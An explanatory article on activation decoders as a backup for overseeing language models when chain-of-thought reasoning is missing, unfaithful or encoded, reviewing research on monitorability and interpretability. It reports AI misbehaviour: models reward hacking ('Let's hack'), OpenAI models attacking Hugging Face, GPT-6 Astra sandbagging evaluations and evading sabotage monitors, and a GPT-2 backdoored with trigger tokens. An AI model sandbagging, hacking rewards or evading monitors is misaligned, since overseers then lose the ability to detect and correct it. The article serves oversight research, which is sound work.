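# Reading latent reasoning with activation decoders when the chain of thought is absent or unfaithful

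## What is hidden when a model's reasoning is absent, unfaithful or encoded?

Activation decoders turn a language model's internal numbers into words. The usual way to learn how a model reached an answer is to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand, but that reasoning can be missing, incomplete or unreadable. Researchers have proposed decoders as a backup for overseeing AI systems in these cases. How much a decoder could recover depends on what information the written reasoning leaves out and where in the model that information remains.

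### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for lay readers, estimates that frontier models probably have about 100 layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position.

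A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. So each token position has one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and interpretability researchers call it the residual stream:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{(what layer } \ell \text{ adds)}$$

Each layer adds the outputs of attention, which fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network that works on one position at a time. After the top layer, the model scores the resulting vector, called the last hidden state, against every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks one token, which becomes input for the next run through the layers, called a forward pass.

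*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) calls each pairing of a layer with a position a site. A 12-layer model processing a 100-token prompt has 1,200 sites, and anyone who wants to read the model's internal state must first choose which ones to examine.

### Why overseers read the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses an arithmetic problem as an illustration. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend? A model with a chain of thought writes 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70, and answers 70. A reader can check each of these steps.

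The same text can be useful for safety. In July 2025, about forty researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.) that developers should watch these chains for signs of intended misbehaviour and avoid losing the ability to do so. They have in mind an automated monitor, which reads a model's text or activations and flags concerning behaviour.

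Korbak and colleagues base their main argument on the transformer architecture. Within a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and attention carries it to later positions. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token. A calculation that needs more serial steps than the layers can perform in one pass must therefore put some of its intermediate results into the text, which serves as working memory. Because models learn to write from human text, people can read these results by default. Korbak and colleagues call this requirement the necessity to think out loud, and they distinguish it from a propensity to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and a monitor can use that text for as long as the habit lasts.

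Chains of thought are also worth reading because of how reasoning models are trained. Developers use reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards the final answer and leaves the chain ungraded, so a chain can contain things that training would have punished in an answer. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward function have written "Let's hack" in their chains. Reading chains has also been useful outside research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine Fortune that it was one of the only ways investigators could piece together how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

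The necessity argument implies only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be elsewhere. The argument also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether all of the most serious harms need much. They call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile, mostly because of how models are trained. With more reinforcement learning on outcomes, the text can drift away from legible English. Developers who grade the chain itself, for brevity or politeness, reward text that looks right whether or not it reflects the computation. Even when they grade only the answer, training puts some of this pressure on the chain, because the same weights write both. New architectures could also remove the need to write out reasoning at all.

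### Four ways the reading fails

Reasoning is most plainly hidden when a model answers without writing out any steps. Given Carmen's puzzles, it prints 70, and whatever represented the 30 and the 40 existed only as activations. Small models can do little reasoning this way. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8k dataset. It solved 16.5% when it answered directly and 42.9% when it wrote out its steps. Larger models can do more without writing, and Korbak and colleagues warn that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models come to do more complex reasoning in their activations.

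Measuring what a model can do without reasoning in text takes more than disabling its chain of thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) needs this measurement for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the model cannot do something dangerous without its chain of thought, monitoring the chain of thought may be enough. But a model without a scratchpad can still reason in its answer to the user. It can also benefit from meaningless filler tokens, which give it extra positions for computation. Both effects complicate the test, and a model that deliberately underperformed would invalidate it.

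In the next case, the model takes intermediate steps as continuous thoughts, which are vectors that go back into the model as its next input in place of written tokens. Those vectors may contain Carmen's 30 and 40, or something quite different.

A chain of thought can also be readable and still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These models date from early 2025, so the rates tell us little about current ones, but the design is still sound because the experimenters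 knew from the switch that the hint had changed the answer.

The experiment has limited implications for monitoring because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out its reasoning. Schulz uses a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between a chain of thought that the model needs to reach its answer and one that only rationalises the answer. In Schulz's reading of the evidence, as of October 2025, models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the chain, but could not be trusted when it only rationalised the answer, which is the case in the hint experiments.

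In the remaining case, the text contains the reasoning but does not show it. Encoded reasoning is undisguised but in a form people cannot read, while steganographic reasoning is hidden in text that appears to be about something else. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits monitorability into legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, roughly whether the text contains what mattered. An unmentioned hint is a gap in coverage, whereas encoded reasoning may leave nothing out and still be illegible.

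### How a model learns to reason in vectors

Continuous thoughts need a closer look, because the experiments with decoders lean heavily on two methods for producing them, Coconut and CODI. An ordinary model turns its last hidden state $h_t$ into a token and then looks up that token's embedding as the next input. A continuous-thought model skips the token. In the notation of Aswal and colleagues, slightly simplified, the next input embedding is

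$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $g$ either leaves the vector as it is or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of such steps the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer. The shortcut widens the channel from the top of the stack to the bottom a great deal. A choice among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens conveys at most 16 bits, while the hidden state of its smallest version has 768 numbers.

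Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues at Meta, uses the vector unchanged. Nobody can write down the correct vectors for a model to imitate, so the researchers remove the written steps gradually during training. The model first learns from complete chains of thought. At the next stage, the researchers replace the first written step with continuous thoughts, two per step for arithmetic. For Carmen's problem, the model has to produce two vectors in place of the line 10 × 3 = 30 and then continue with 5 × 8 = 40. The following stage replaces that line too. By the end, the model produces six vectors between the question and the answer.

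Only the remaining text counts towards the training loss. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains the vectors to help the model predict what comes later, not to compress the sentences they replaced. Anyone decoding the first two vectors in Carmen's problem therefore can't assume that they contain a 30.

The trained GPT-2 solved 34.1% of the GSM8k problems, about two-thirds of the way from the score for direct answers to the score for written chains of thought. Without the stage-by-stage training schedule it solved 14.4%, worse than answering directly. As a control, Hao and colleagues kept the schedule but replaced the continuous thoughts with a fixed "pause" token, which cannot carry a result from one step to the next. This variant reached 24.1% on GSM8k, so the vectors apparently added ten points. On ProsQA, a logic dataset the team built to require search, it reached 96.6% against Coconut's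 97.0%. Feeding the vectors back therefore contributed almost nothing on ProsQA, even though Coconut beat written chains there by almost twenty points. High accuracy after latent training is thus poor evidence that the latent steps did the reasoning.

CODI takes a different route to the same kind of model. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one set of weights on two tasks at once. As teacher, the model learns to write the chain of thought and the answer. As student, it sees the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. What connects the two is the activation at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer itself. The training objective is a weighted sum:

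$$L = a L_T + b L_S + c D$$

The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed, and $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the teacher's and student's usual losses for predicting text. The last term, $D$, measures the distance between the student's and teacher's activations at the colon, averaged over all layers. Training reduces $D$ by changing only the student's activations. The idea is that the teacher's activations at the colon contain information from the written steps, so student activations that match them contain equivalent information. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's chain, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from there and its activations would reflect less of the reasoning. CODI also passes each hidden state through a learned two-layer network before feeding it back, so its $g$ is not the identity.

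With GPT-2, this brought the student to 43.7% on GSM8k, against 44.1% for written chains. The gap was wider on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, at 55.6% against 61.6%. Of the two methods, CODI puts fewer constraints on the vectors a decoder would read. It supervises the student only at the colon and at the answer, so the six vectors in between may take any form that leads the model to the answer.

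In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a small model in which such vectors arguably carry harmful reasoning while the answers look fine. He trained GPT-2 with Coconut's method on 10,000 social scenarios and planted two trigger tokens. In the training examples, immoral reasoning led to a moral answer when only the first trigger was present and to an immoral answer when both were. The trained model gave moral answers 91.7% of the time with the first trigger alone and 12.4% of the time with both.

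To detect the hidden difference, Ramjee used probes, small classifiers that are trained on activations and output a score but no text. He reports their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. He trained the probes on cases where the answers differed and tested them on cases where both answers were usually moral. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first continuous thought and fell steadily to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning harm early and then suppressing it. The design does not rule out the simpler explanation that the probes only detected the first trigger, which appeared in every positive example and no negative example in both the training and test data. Such probes would also have transferred to the test cases, and their scores would presumably fade with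 distance from the trigger.

### Models that loop in depth

Depth-recurrent models, or looped transformers, hide computation by running the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers embed the input, a block of four layers repeatedly updates an internal state, and two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the eight physical layers act like 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The model still writes a token after each set of loops, so a chain of thought remains possible. Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, explains a limit that matters for oversight. Attention reaches earlier positions only through the layer below, so the hidden serial computation can be long but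 is bounded by the unrolled depth. In Coconut, the vectors pass from one position to the next, so the chain can in principle be as long as the developer likes. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn can also start each token from the last state of the previous one, without extra training. Arike calls this by far the most concerning part of their paper, although it did not seem to improve performance. Each additional loop also makes every token slower to produce and, in standard implementations, increases the memory the model needs (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

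### Where things stand in late 2026

The continuous-thought models that outside researchers have analyzed are very small. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter Llama, as did Aswal and colleagues. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication on Llama, the model solved 59.4% of the arithmetic problems with a written chain of thought, 56.0% with CODI and 35.7% with Coconut. These lower scores may help explain why larger continuous-thought models are scarce. No lab appears to have announced a frontier model that reasons in continuous thoughts.

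The nearest candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 and which reportedly loops in depth. Kahn, following the publication The Information, writes that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also co-authored the paper by Korbak and colleagues, objected more to the alarm than to the claim. He and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Pachocki put the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, one forward pass through Astra has at most about twice as many serial steps as one through GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the account of data and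 training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits recurrent depth, and Pachocki has only promised to give details later. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the preceding model. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, so the decline is not limited to cases where Astra was told to evade monitoring.

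The cause of GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability remains open. A looped architecture is a natural candidate, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats even the existence of the loops as rumour. According to a summary by 华尔街见闻, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs to write out less reasoning. This plausibly explains shorter chains of thought, but it fits less well with a line from the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". If Astra does worse than its predecessor at comparable lengths, shorter chains cannot be the full explanation.

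OpenAI describes only one of the four failures, omission. It has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as the necessity argument would predict. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because flags would also become rarer if misbehaviour became harder to spot. OpenAI concludes from these results that auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought are important.

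## How do activation decoders turn internal states into text?

Activation decoders differ mainly in how much computation they use to turn an activation into words. The logit lens needs only a matrix already in the model being studied (the target model), while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs two more language models, both built from copies of the target. The extra computation lets the decoder produce whole sentences, but makes it harder to tell whether a statement came from the activation or from the decoder.

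### Reading off the nearest tokens

A language model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its last hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row for each token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does the same to an activation from an earlier layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, write the operation as

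$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix. A token scores highly when the activation points in much the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the researcher reads the top few tokens.

A model uses its output matrix only after the final layer, but the matrix can also decode vectors from middle layers. The usual explanation is that a prediction can build up gradually in the residual stream, in the form that the output matrix takes as input.

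Suppose a model answers Carmen's puzzle problem with only "70", and a researcher applies the logit lens at every layer of the last position before the answer. If the model works out the 30 and represents it the same way as a 30 it is about to write, the token "30" should move up the lens's ranked list of tokens at some layer, and "70" should later replace it. If the model represents the 30 in some other way, the list will show unrelated tokens even though the model has worked out the number. Even a successful reading leaves out most of the reasoning, including that the 30 stands for minutes spent on crosswords and that the model is going to add it to 40.

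The lens also works much less well in early layers, where activations look least like the final ones. The tuned lens tries to correct for this. Researchers run a body of text through the model, collect pairs of activations from layer $\ell$ and the last layer $L$, and fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum \lVert A h_\ell + b - h_L \rVert^2$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so this is the squared distance between the corrected activation and the real final one. The researchers then apply the output matrix to $A h_\ell + b$. The regression needs no human labels, because the model supplies both activations in each pair. But it favours information that helps predict the final activation, so the tuned lens should mostly show what answer the model is moving towards. An intermediate result that the model has finished using by the last layer has little effect on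 the fit.

### Patching an activation into a second prompt

Patching methods use a language model's ability to write descriptions to turn activations into text. A researcher runs the target model on a source prompt and saves one activation. They then run the model on a different prompt that contains a placeholder, such as a question mark. At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one, and the model writes a continuation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call any set-up of this kind a Patchscope. The second run may use another model, and the researcher may transform the activation before inserting it. The logit lens is the special case in which the activation goes directly to the last layer.

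The output depends on the second prompt. The repetition in "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?" makes the model more likely to name the token that the patched activation represents. If the prompt is "Tell me facts about X" and the activation replaces X, the model writes a description.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the first kind of prompt on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, measuring how well each method predicted the model's next token from an intermediate activation. From layer 10 upwards, patching beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models. On twelve tasks about facts and common sense, it outperformed trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five, with no training data. The descriptions also suggested something a list of tokens could not reveal, that the model needed several layers to identify whom "Alexander the Great" referred to. As the model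 processed the last word of the phrase, patched activations from successive layers produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

Patching can also help when a model has the facts needed for an answer but fails to combine them. On questions that required two steps of factual reasoning, it raised accuracy from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% for chain of thought. But the experimenter has to know which two steps the question needs.

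The second run doesn't include the source prompt, so any information it takes from that prompt must have come through the patched vector. But the output can also contain information that wasn't in the vector. If a researcher patches an activation for France into "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris", the vector may have held the capital, or it may have held only the country, and the later layers supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the computation after the patch. The same ambiguity applies to all the decoders in the rest of this section, and training makes it more serious because a trained decoder is better at supplying missing information.

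SelfIE, which Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao also published in 2024, likewise patches activations into a prompt and has the model interpret them. Both methods are difficult for a model that hasn't been trained for the task, because it has never received a vector from its own middle layers in place of a word or learned to describe one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the problem that trained decoders were designed to solve.

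### Training a decoder to answer questions

Training a decoder requires activations paired with correct descriptions, but no ready-made dataset of these exists because nobody knows what an activation means. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built one in *LatentQA*. They put an instruction (the control), such as "act like a pirate", before an ordinary message (the stimulus) and run the target model on both. A GPT model writes questions and answers about the control, for instance about the assistant's tone. They then patch the target's activations from the stimulus into a copy of the target, ask the copy the questions, and fine-tune it to give the known answers.

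This works because attention carries information about the pirate instruction into the target model's activations on the later message, where the decoder has to learn to find it. A probe would need separate training for each property, such as tone or topic, but with LatentQA the researcher can name the property in the question.

Pan and colleagues trained their decoder only on questions about such instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked whether more varied training data would produce a general-purpose decoder, which they call an activation oracle. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. With the adapter switched off, the same network is the target and produces the activations.

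A prompt to the oracle looks like this: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The number says which layer the activations came from, and each question mark is a placeholder for one activation. The oracle processes the prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder it then adds the target's activation $v$ to its own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

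The formula divides $v$ by its own length and multiplies it by the length of $h$, which gives the two vectors equal weight. If the oracle's own vector has length 50 and the incoming one has length 400, the incoming vector is scaled down to 50. Activations from different layers vary a lot in size, as do the differences between activations that researchers sometimes want to decode. With this scaling, researchers don't have to calibrate each source by hand.

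Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation with the activation being decoded. When Karvonen and colleagues did the same after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew during training to about 100,000 times their normal length. They fixed the problem by adding the two activations instead, with their lengths matched.

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 come from LatentQA. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions that Karvonen and colleagues made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle has to write out the text just before or just after the place where the activation came from. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any corpus. Training took ten hours on a single H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

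Training on a mixture of data types improved the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues compared four versions across twelve combinations of model and test, starting from the untrained model and adding one type of data at a time. The version trained on the full mixture scored best in ten combinations and within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Part of the gain came from variety alone, since a mixed set of 400,000 examples beat an equally large set without the text-prediction task on most measures.

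Drawing 60% of the examples from that task rewards an oracle for recovering the surrounding text, which it can then use to answer many questions. Researchers call this text inversion, and the drawback is that it can be mistaken for reading the model's reasoning.

### The hidden-word test

A test can rule out text inversion only if the answer is absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to play Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it. The word doesn't appear in the training examples either, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

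The experimenters told each model to reveal its secret word, and the model deflected. They then passed the activations from that prompt to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. The oracle can't have copied the word from the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain it. It had also never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, let alone one with a secret.

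An oracle that is wrong four times out of five is not much use to an investigator by itself, especially as its answers don't show which ones are guesses. The score also depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. The 21% came from feeding in the whole prompt. Using only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better, and it raised the score of an oracle trained on LatentQA data alone from 4.4% to 21.6%. For that oracle, changing the position improved the score about as much as adding the other 936,000 training examples. In a real audit, investigators don't know the secret in advance, so they can't score different positions to find the best one.

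Interpretability tools do not always beat prompting the model. In another of the tests, models followed a hidden instruction that they received in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best interpretability baseline, but methods that only prompted the model did better than both. Prompting works less well on a model that conceals information when questioned, which is also when an overseer has most reason to examine its internal states.

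Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt, a kind of input it had never trained on. They asked it only to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that read the answers could generally identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It did about as well as it did with a specialised method that needed tuning for each task.

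### Better questions for the oracle

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the first oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and that they confabulate when a user pushes for specifics, making statements the activation does not support. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced part of this to LatentQA's questions. Many ask about details of a complicated prompt that the activations probably don't retain, so an oracle that must answer anyway learns to guess or to stay general.

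Their replacement starts from chains of thought that the target model wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits each chain in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. Sonnet has instructions to choose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but that its activations could plausibly answer. In Carmen's problem, the split might fall after 10 × 3 = 30, with a question about what the model will do next. (That particular question would fail the test, since anyone who has read the problem can guess the answer.)

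This is a clever source of labels because the model's later text shows how its reasoning continued. But Sonnet has no access to the activations, so it can only guess which questions they could answer, and some of the questions may train the oracle to forecast a likely continuation.

Bauer and colleagues made three further changes. In the text-prediction task, they replaced web text with text written by the target model, reasoning that this is what an overseer will want to decode. They fed in activations from five neighbouring layers, centred just under two-thirds of the way up the model. They also doubled the injection strength so that the injected vector outweighs the oracle's own.

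To measure the effect on Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues built a set of tests called AObench, whose overall score is adjusted so that guessing earns zero. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. Swapping in only the new questions raised the score to 0.310, the largest single improvement, while replacing only the web text raised it to 0.274. A separate score for avoiding hallucinations ended at about 85%, although it first got worse, because an oracle that makes specific claims can be shown to be wrong more often. The researchers describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial.

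They also suggest filtering an oracle's guesses by asking the same question ten times and keeping only the cases in which at least eight answers agree. On their version of the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. With the filter, 94.3% of the remaining cases were right, but only about a fifth of the cases passed.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Question-answering decoders need known answers to train on, and these come from text, so there are no labels for reasoning that a model never writes down. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem by scoring a description on whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.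 Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as a round trip from activation to text and back.

The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation, rescaled to a set length, replaces one token's embedding in that prompt, and the verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the verbalizer received the activation at the line break. Its text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and Opus went on to end the second line with "rabbit." The text also mentioned a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

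The reconstructor makes the return trip. It is another copy of the target, cut off at the layer from which the activation came. It processes the description and nothing else, and a learned linear transformation turns its activation at the final token into an estimate of the original. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is the average squared distance between the two:

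$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what the average alone would give.

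Both halves learn from the same loss, but in different ways. For the reconstructor it is ordinary regression. The description is the input, the original activation is the target, and each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer can't learn like this, because it picks words one at a time and a small change in its weights doesn't change a chosen word smoothly. It learns by reinforcement instead, with the reward

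$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training compares their reconstruction errors. If four descriptions led to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training would make the last more likely and the first less likely. Each step scores the descriptions with a fixed reconstructor. Training updates the reconstructor in parallel, so it improves along with the verbalizer.

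Nothing in the reward asks for readable English, or even for a description that has anything to do with what the activation means. Any string of tokens will do if the reconstructor can decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on two safeguards. The first is a KL penalty, which lowers the verbalizer's reward as its word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. With a weight $\beta$, and leaving out a logarithm that they also apply to the reward, the verbalizer maximises

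$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(h, z)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}$$

The other safeguard is to train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries before reinforcement learning. Without this training, a copy of the target produces nonsense when an activation replaces a word, as expected from the weakness of untrained patching. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with progress roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. On Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

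The warm start helps keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without it, they degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went on rising. But the summaries used in the warm start aren't neutral, because the researchers ask Opus to imagine which features a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut, and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". At the end of training, the verbalizer still writes headed paragraphs in the style of these summaries. What it includes in a description is therefore initially based on one model's guess about another, and reinforcement learning corrects that guess only where a correction improves reconstruction.

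### Does a good reconstruction mean a good description?

Some evidence suggests that descriptions improve as the FVE rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew part of what the activation should contain, and scores on all five tasks rose during training. Some of the gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% for the Opus 4.6 NLA on one classification task. The FVE is also a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks.

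In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design on Qwen3-8B, but with less favorable results. His decoder and encoder correspond to the verbalizer and reconstructor, and he also used a KL penalty. He first trained the decoder on LatentQA questions and text prediction instead of summaries. His system's reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8, a measure that compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they match.

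The descriptions were distinctive enough to identify the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they were often wrong. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The decoder had kept the structure and replaced the details, which apparently did little harm to reconstruction.

Chalnev's arithmetic test shows why this matters for hidden reasoning. He gave Qwen expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and decoded the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, none of the 50 descriptions contained it. Yet a probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the activations contained that digit. One plausible reason is that a digit accounts for much less of an activation's variance than the text's topic and style do. A decoder that learns from reconstruction would then use its words to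 describe topic and style, and would leave out details like the 30 in Carmen's problem. Chalnev's system was small, he calls the results early, and he allowed only 128 tokens of text, compared with nearly 500 for Anthropic's NLAs. But training for reconstruction creates the same incentive in both systems.

### What each decoder asks of its reader

| Decoder | What it produces | What it learns from | What the reader supplies |
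|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A ranked list of single tokens | Nothing; the tuned lens needs pairs of earlier and final activations | A layer and position |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | A continuation of a prompt | Nothing, unless the researcher fits a mapping | A layer, a position and a prompt |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | An answer to a question | Questions with answers known from text; oracles also learn from surrounding text | One or more activations and a question |
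| NLA | A few short paragraphs | Unlabelled activations, after a warm start on model-written summaries | A layer and position |

The last column matters most when an overseer doesn't know what is wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over one such conversation and found references to Russian well before the reply began, which led them to a batch of faulty training data. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question. A question also gives away part of its answer. If a researcher asks whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle can produce a plausible yes without using the activation, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. However, an oracle can also take open questions, as in the experiment with activation differences,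 and an overseer with a definite suspicion may have to read a lot of NLA output before finding any mention of it.

Users of any decoder must choose where in the model to read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced text about those flaws. The text from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual habits that resulted from the training, but never the idea behind them.

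The middle column of the table shows a different weakness, which is that a decoder may draw conclusions the target model never reached. Anthropic's blog post on activation oracles gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationality could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief. The logit lens and simple probes have much less capacity for such inferences, which is a reason to keep using them even though they express so little. The risk is greatest for multi-step reasoning. An oracle that recovers Carmen's question from the activations can do the arithmetic itself, and its answer would look the same whether or not the target model had computed 30.

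Since an NLA learns to interpret activations without labelled answers, it might make a better starting point for an oracle than a plain language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning verbalizers for Opus 4.6 on LatentQA's questions. All of the resulting oracles beat one that had no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the verbalizer that had only been through the warm start sometimes produced the better oracle. Much of the benefit may therefore come just from earlier exposure to activations as input.

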